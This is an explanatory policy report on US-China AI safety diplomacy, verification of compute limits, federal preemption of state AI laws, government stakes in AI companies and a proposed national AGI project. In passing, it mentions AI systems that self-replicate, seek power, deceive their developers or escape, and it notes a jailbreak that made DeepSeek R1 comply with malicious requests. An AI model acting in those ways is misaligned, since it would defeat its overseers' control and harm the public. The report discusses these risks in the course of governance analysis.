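| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

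The dialogue began in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it AI.

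Trump wanted little from the talks. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He then posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

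The incident channel is the most useful result so far. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel also depends on companies quickly telling their own government about incidents. State disclosure laws give developers days to report an incident, but a government deciding whether to retaliate may have only a few hours.

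A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because the militaries would have to respond if an accident looked like an attack.

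After the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent announced what sounded like a larger agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then on "major military actions". The first wording would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. Bessent did not explain what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved, but can hardly check them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a general appeal from Xi to keep AI under human control.

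In February 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Nine months later, in the Shenzhen agreement, the president and China's leader agreed to a limit that sounds similar. The Pentagon might reply that it objected to a supplier setting the limit, not to the limit itself. If so, it could show this by writing the agreement into its directives, in terms precise enough for an officer to follow.

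### Safety talks or trade talks?

Bessent and He are also their countries' chief trade negotiators, so a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade and export controls. Trade officials meet often, which helps in a crisis. But they are not experts on whether a model deceives its testers, and they have other goods to bargain over. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. The new US-China Board of Trade seems to leave out AI and advanced chips, as the Council on Foreign Relations observed in May, so the AI dialogue is an obvious place to raise them.

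Trading chips for safety might reduce risk, for example if China accepted inspections of its largest data centres in return for some H200s. The danger is that each government treats safety itself as a concession to the other. Beijing could suspend the incident channel after the next export control, as it suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, even though a warning about an escaped model protects both countries.

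Both sides also treat the talks as a contest for status. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in the talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. These attitudes do not prevent the two sides from exchanging warnings, but they make it harder for either to admit an accident.

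### What the companies have done

Company researchers met Chinese experts before the US and Chinese governments held any AI talks. The *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere attended two unofficial meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023, with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The White House knew about the meetings. In March 2024 another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a statement in Beijing that proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, launch serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers. The signatories included leading Western and Chinese scientists and the head of Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.AI.

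Such statements aren't binding, and Zhipu still released capable open-weight models after signing. But scientists can discuss an idea years before an official dares to propose it. They also get to know each other, which helps when a government suddenly needs someone who can explain a technical warning.

American companies cooperate more closely with each other, but not with Chinese companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum has no Chinese members, and admitting one would be politically difficult while the US government accuses several leading Chinese developers of copying American models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports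 that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy, which increased suspicion of business ties with China. The affair did not involve safety research, but it will probably make other executives more careful about whom they meet.

Supporting safety talks with China differs from wanting to do business there. Anthropic has called for agreements with China, yet it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and wants tight limits on chips. Nvidia called for engagement with China for years, but it mostly wanted sales. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Apple's Tim Cook were expected at the state dinner for Xi in September. A company can raise safety at such a dinner. We can tell the two aims apart by asking what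 would change if a company got what it wanted. If Nvidia did, China would have more chips but no new obligation to use them safely.

The day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei suggested starting with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and, finally, a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Both men have called for a slower pace of AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

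The two chief executives' appeals deserve some credit, because slower progress would reduce the growth that investors are paying for. But they risk little by making them when the American government is unlikely to act. Experts told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Roytburg adds that only a few rich companies could easily afford the testing and verification they propose. Other companies have their own reasons to disagree. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face depends on open models, told the council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not fully support the two chief executives either.

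Amodei's support for a slowdown is also conditional. At Davos in January 2026 he said he would prefer slower progress, but an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He preferred to stop selling chips to China, which would let a few Western companies agree on the pace among themselves. This would suit Anthropic, and it depends on chip restrictions working much better than they have. With Chinese models only about 90 days behind, Western companies can't slow down for long without involving China.

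### Which safety topics can rivals share?

In the early 1960s, American officials publicised the idea of electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. They hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The general idea was safe to share, but a detailed design might have helped someone defeat the locks.

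Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) look for similar opportunities in AI in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each kind of safety research, they consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that methods of verification and shared protocols are the most suitable. Applying their questions more widely gives a rough ranking, from easy to hard:

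| Topic | Benefit to both countries | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| How to report an incident | Faster warnings | Almost nothing |
| Ways to verify an agreement | Limits that both can trust | Ideas for evading the checks |
| Tests for deception | Earlier signs of losing control | A little insight into training |
| Tests for hacking or biological weapons | Earlier signs of misuse | A guide to what its models still lack |
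| Protecting model weights | Fewer thefts by criminals | Protection from the other side's spies |
| Training models to follow instructions | More obedient models | Better products and weapons |

Protecting model weights is the clearest example of how an agency's interest can differ from safety. Everyone is safer if criminals can't steal a Chinese model and the model can't copy itself to outside computers. But the NSA presumably wants to be able to steal it, so American officials have a reason not to teach Chinese companies good security. They could still share basic advice that would stop criminals but not the NSA.

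Research on making models obedient is hard for rival countries to share because it also makes the models more useful, including to armies. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is a sensible topic if they discuss general methods and leave out the hacking exercises themselves. But the White House still refuses to publish its own framework for reviewing models, so Chinese officials might learn more about American testing than small American developers can, which would be odd. Publishing the unclassified parts of the framework would fix this.

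### How could either side check?

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations without an outside safety review. Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might enforce such a rule in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Each country declares its advanced chips and where they are.
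2. Every chip regularly records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. This is a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The chip's owner must be unable to alter the record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The owner shows which training runs produced those fingerprints, and the inspectors repeat short pieces of the training to see whether the results match.

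Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a country has N chips, a secret training run uses k of them, and inspectors check s at random, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^s.

About 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in a year. If a country declared a million such chips and used 8,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it by checking about 375 of the million chips.

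The task becomes harder as developers learn to use compute more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, about 900 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model two years later. The inspectors would have to lower the limit to match and check about 3,400 chips for the same chance of success.

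Undeclared chips are a more serious problem, because sampling can't find a chip that isn't on the list. The 8,000 chips would use about 11 megawatts, far less than the giant data centres that satellites can easily spot. Smuggled chips make the list unreliable from the start. Secret domestic production would do the same, and China is trying to replace American chips with its own. Both Huawei and Nvidia would therefore have to build the checks into their chips, and each government would have to trust the other country's hardware. Beijing has already summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip could track its users.

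Repeating a piece of training could also expose the developer's methods and weights. To reduce this risk, the two countries could repeat it in a sealed facility they had built together, with computers that report only whether the results match. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe further options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, including separate monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. They want several independent methods, so that cheating would require defeating them all, but warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies.

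Security agencies would resist inspection of their data centres. If they won exemptions, like those the American government secured when it joined the chemical weapons treaty, a state could move a forbidden training run to the exempt sites. Even perfect records of training would not show how an army uses a finished model. An officer could show an inspector a drone that waits for human approval, then change its software the next morning to remove that requirement. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions will therefore rest mostly on trust.

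### Why companies still need governments

Several developers seem more willing than the White House to accept limits, which is one argument for letting companies make the agreements. Companies can also do some things faster. If American law allowed it, a laboratory that discovered a dangerous fault could warn a Chinese competitor the same day, without waiting for a summit.

A company can't bind its competitors, and its next chief executive may drop its promises. American companies that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting output. Only a government can exempt them from that law, force reluctant companies to join, let foreign inspectors into a data centre or promise what its army will do.

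States can make commitments that outlast their leaders, but Trump and Xi haven't made any on AI. Their agreements consist of announcements and an official's account of a conversation, and either leader could abandon them at any time. A treaty may not last either. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. But a treaty sets out a procedure for leaving, so the other side gets notice, and it usually states what counts as a violation.

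The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for at the UN would probably reduce risk more than leaving AI alone, as Trump wants. They would lower the chance of an accidental war, and verification would let both countries slow down without fear of falling behind. Companies would still have to report incidents and help design the checks, much as chemical companies helped design inspections. The case for the incident channel is strong even if neither government trusts the other, but the case for a verified slowdown is weaker for now because the verification technology isn't ready.

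Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could agree there on which incidents require a call and how soon it must be made, without either country having to give up any chips.

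## When company and government interests merge

When a company and a government want the same thing, neither has much reason to point out what is wrong with it, so any check has to come from someone else. If they disagree, each has reasons to expose the other's mistakes. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable offline, for example, Anthropic published tests suggesting that weaker models could do the same things, and officials told reporters what they thought Anthropic had left out. Outsiders learned far more from the dispute than either side would otherwise have told them.

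### Deregulating to beat China

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and several companies framed their answers in terms of national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes their submissions at length. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Two years earlier, OpenAI had told the Senate that the most capable models should need a licence or registration.

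Anthropic fits this pattern less well than Abiri suggests. In its submission, the company complained about regulatory barriers, but it seems to have meant mainly those affecting power supply and the government's own use of AI. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

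OpenAI and Google would save money and trouble if they did not have to follow different rules in different states, and the administration wanted a lead over China. But state safety laws could hardly have been slowing frontier developers at the time, because California's governor had vetoed the main bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024 and no other state had passed one.

### Attempts to override state laws

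| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in a budget bill | The Senate removed a softened version by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | A renewed Republican push in Congress | No law |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
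| March 2026 | A White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| July 2026 | A draft Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November 2026 |

Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covered the November attempt, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces what followed. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. EPIC wants strong state laws, but its basic point is sound. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president cannot create federal law simply by signing an order.

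Pressure from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI may have influenced Colorado, which replaced its AI law in May 2026 before any court had ruled on their lawsuits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The old law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the change matters little for catastrophic risk.

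A narrower bill in Congress matters more. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override some state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave many other state laws alone, including protections for children, but those three areas bear most directly on catastrophe and include the subjects of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

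On 19 November Trahan proposed that the federal rules act as a floor, so that states could keep stronger laws but not weaker ones. This would be much safer than a ceiling, because a state could respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. But companies would still face some of the variation between state laws that they complain about, and courts would have to decide which laws count as stronger.

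Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal ban on state safety laws less likely. But Trump can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differences between state laws to persist after the election, though Congress may also pass a federal standard.

If the original ten-year ban had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and outsiders would have lost a way to hold developers to their own safety frameworks. The White House and some of the largest companies wanted to block state laws, but state governments and a nearly unanimous Senate stopped the ban.

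### Why deregulation may spread between countries

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country gives up safety rules now to gain a lead, and expects to write better rules once it has won. If its rival reasons the same way, neither gains much. Suppose developers in each of two countries have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that harms both, and loosening the rules doubles that chance but speeds up research. If one country loosens its rules, it gets ahead, and the other has a reason to follow. Once both have done so, neither has gained a lead and the combined risk has risen from about 2% a year to about 4%. (These numbers are invented.)

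Abiri argues that the bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules cause serious delay, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

There is good evidence that leads are short. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri also cites a standard knowledge test on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but this is weaker evidence, because scores bunch together when the best models approach full marks.

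Some safety rules slow developers much more than others. If the government reviewed every model for 30 days before release, developers could work on the next model in the meantime, so a 90-day lead would shrink to 60 days once, not by another month with every release. A rule that slowed research itself by 10% would set developers back more than a month every year. Publishing a safety framework should delay them far less than either. Abiri argues that good rules can even speed up innovation, but much of the research cited concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

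Abiri points out that a developer's safeguards also protect its own country. If a government lets companies skip testing whether their models help people make biological weapons, terrorists at home and abroad may benefit before any army does. A country that hurries to build a system it cannot control gains nothing in the long run by finishing first.

The claim that one country's deregulation causes another's has less support. Abiri's main Chinese example is from July 2023, when China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on AI services. The United States was then moving towards more oversight, so American deregulation cannot have been the cause, though competition may have been. China also kept compulsory registration and security assessments. Europe is a better example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's strictest requirements,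 partly because it worried about competitiveness.

### Would caution hand the lead to someone worse?

The usual reply is that slower American progress would help a less careful rival. Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to "outrace them in innovation" rather than copy European rules. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with different values.

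Abiri's own evidence supports this reply. If Chinese developers are only about three months behind, a six-month American pause would probably put them ahead. They may also be less careful about misuse. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1 complied with far more malicious requests than American models did, and many leading Chinese models have open weights. China's compulsory pre-release checks are stricter on paper than American federal law, but they mostly cover political content.

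The reply is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a poor one against a law that makes developers publish their safety plans or report accidents, because complying takes them very little time. The reply also depends on American developers staying more careful, yet some of the people who make it are trying to remove the rules that encourage care.

### Control without ownership

Nationalisation usually means a state takes ownership of a private company. In soft nationalisation, the state gains control in steps, through rules, contracts and access, while private investors keep their shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written around the time of the dispute over Fable, describes a likely sequence of these steps in the United States. It also reports that Anthropic engineers were already working inside the NSA.

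| Stage | What the government gains | American example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results and early access | Government tests of unreleased models |
| Conditional permission | A say in who may use a model | The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Models and staff for secret work | Anthropic engineers inside the NSA |
| Full nationalisation | Legal control of the company | None |

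According to the essay, Washington is likely to consider full nationalisation only after a severe shock, such as a model with an obviously dangerous new ability, a huge training run that officials discover too late, or a Chinese breakthrough. The law is one obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Cost is another, because the Constitution requires fair compensation, and investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026.

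Beijing has less need to take over AI companies because it can already steer them through registration, computing subsidies, government contracts and informal instructions. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the companies valuable. But each government tends to see the other's measures as preparation for conflict. Chinese analysts point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles limit the state, while American analysts often assume that Chinese developers are effectively state-owned.

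Under soft nationalisation, a company can still refuse a contract, go to court or complain in public, which preserves some of the benefit of conflict. But officials can also control a product without clearly taking responsibility for it. When the government restricts a model through informal requests, as it did with GPT-5.6, voters and courts may struggle to find out who made the decision and why.

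### What a government share would change

In June 2026 Trump told reporters that it would be "a beautiful thing" for the public to become a partner in AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pressing the idea on the administration for more than a year. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI held early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund that could pay dividends to citizens. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into children's savings accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

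Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger measure, a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Fortune (2026), the government would get voting rights and board seats, which Sanders argued would let it block decisions that might harm Americans.

Even a small stake would give the government a reason to let a company release its models quickly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) made this point in July, while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely. If withdrawing a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with 50% would lose $43 billion. Sanders's plan would give officials the votes to insist on caution, but the government would lose far more money if that caution lowered the company's value. If the shares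 in OpenAI's plan came without votes, the government would have a conflict of interest and no shareholder control over the company.

One fair objection to this worry is that the federal government's 21% tax on corporate profits already gives it a larger interest in successful AI companies than a 5% stake would. But a shareholding ties the government to particular companies, whereas tax revenue comes from whichever companies do well, including new ones. Everyone can also see the shareholding's value fall on the day an official orders a recall. If all the leading developers gave up the same share, officials would have less reason to favour one of them, but they might still protect the group from newcomers or from free open-weight models.

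A government stake in a company can also replace conditions that protect the public. The government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by the following July. But the government gave up terms attached to an earlier $2.2 billion grant, including its right to take money back (Fortune, 2026). A government negotiating for shares in an AI company might similarly accept less testing.

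A company with a government shareholder may expect gentler reviews, more contracts and a rescue, which would give it less reason to be careful. Altman says he wants the public to share in AI's gains. That may be true, but the gift would also have cost OpenAI little, and the company needed political goodwill as it prepared to sell shares to the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the gift looked like a "political move". David Sacks, Trump's adviser and usually an ally of the industry, warned against government stakes, partly because of what Democrats might do with them.

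If the aim is only to share the money, there are safer ways to do it. An independent fund could hold non-voting shares in many companies, with no role for the officials who review models. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, suggested the simpler option of taxing the companies.

### Should there be a single national project?

Some people want to go much further and combine the leading American developers into one project under government direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this would happen by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to work with the state much as Boeing does with the Pentagon, rather than lose their property outright. The case for such a project, part of it his, rests on five claims:

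1. AI far more capable than people may arrive within a few years, and could give its owner a decisive military advantage.
2. Companies cannot protect it from Chinese spies without the government.
3. A single project would end the race between American companies.
4. It would use its lead to make the system safe.
5. An elected government should hold such power, not a chief executive.

The claim about military advantage is also an argument against the project, because a Chinese government that accepted the claim would have a strong reason to sabotage the project, start its own or attack before the Americans finished. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and conclude that the beliefs behind a race are also good reasons to avoid one. China could easily guess the purpose of such a project. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on relations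 with China publicly recommended a programme to build AI as capable as humans, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

Better security is the most practical reason for a single project. In the earlier example, four companies had a 34% yearly chance of at least one theft. Merging them would reduce that to 20%, even if the project attracted twice as many spies as one company. But better security at all four companies cut the chance to 4% without a merger, and the government could help with that. State secrecy is also far from perfect. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union, which closely copied it for its first nuclear test in 1949.

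A single project would stop American companies from racing each other, provided the government also stopped anyone from starting a new one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought accept this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), but think the effect on the race with China could go either way. If four equal companies combined their compute, the project would have four times as much as each had before. At the growth rates used earlier for chip controls, that is worth up to about six months of progress. The project could spend that time on testing, or reach dangerous abilities that much sooner. China could also offset much of the gain by merging its own developers.

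Whether the project would use its lead to work on safety depends on who runs it. One advantage over the present arrangement is that its managers would not have to fear being overtaken by another American company during a pause. But large secret projects are hard to stop. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having one, Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience, the only scientist known to have done so. The work continued after Germany surrendered.

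Voters can remove an elected president, but a single project would give the same leaders the most capable AI, the armed forces and the power to classify evidence of their own mistakes. Hadshar and Davidson consider this concentration of power the main reason to oppose centralisation. If several companies develop AI, unhappy researchers can move to a competitor, customers can compare models, and a company can refuse an order, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Anyone inside a single project who quit or refused an order would have to leave the field.

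Power could become concentrated even with separate companies, since one of them might automate its research and leave the others behind. A public project with strong oversight from Congress could be safer than relying on separate companies. But Congress would have to establish that oversight before the project became too important to interrupt, and so far the White House has not even published the unclassified rules for its voluntary reviews.

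On balance, the case against a single project is stronger for now. The government could help several companies protect their model weights, and Congress could require all of them to slow down together, without putting them under one command. If that failed, Congress could still create a national project. Breaking one up would be much harder once its leaders controlled the best AI in the world.
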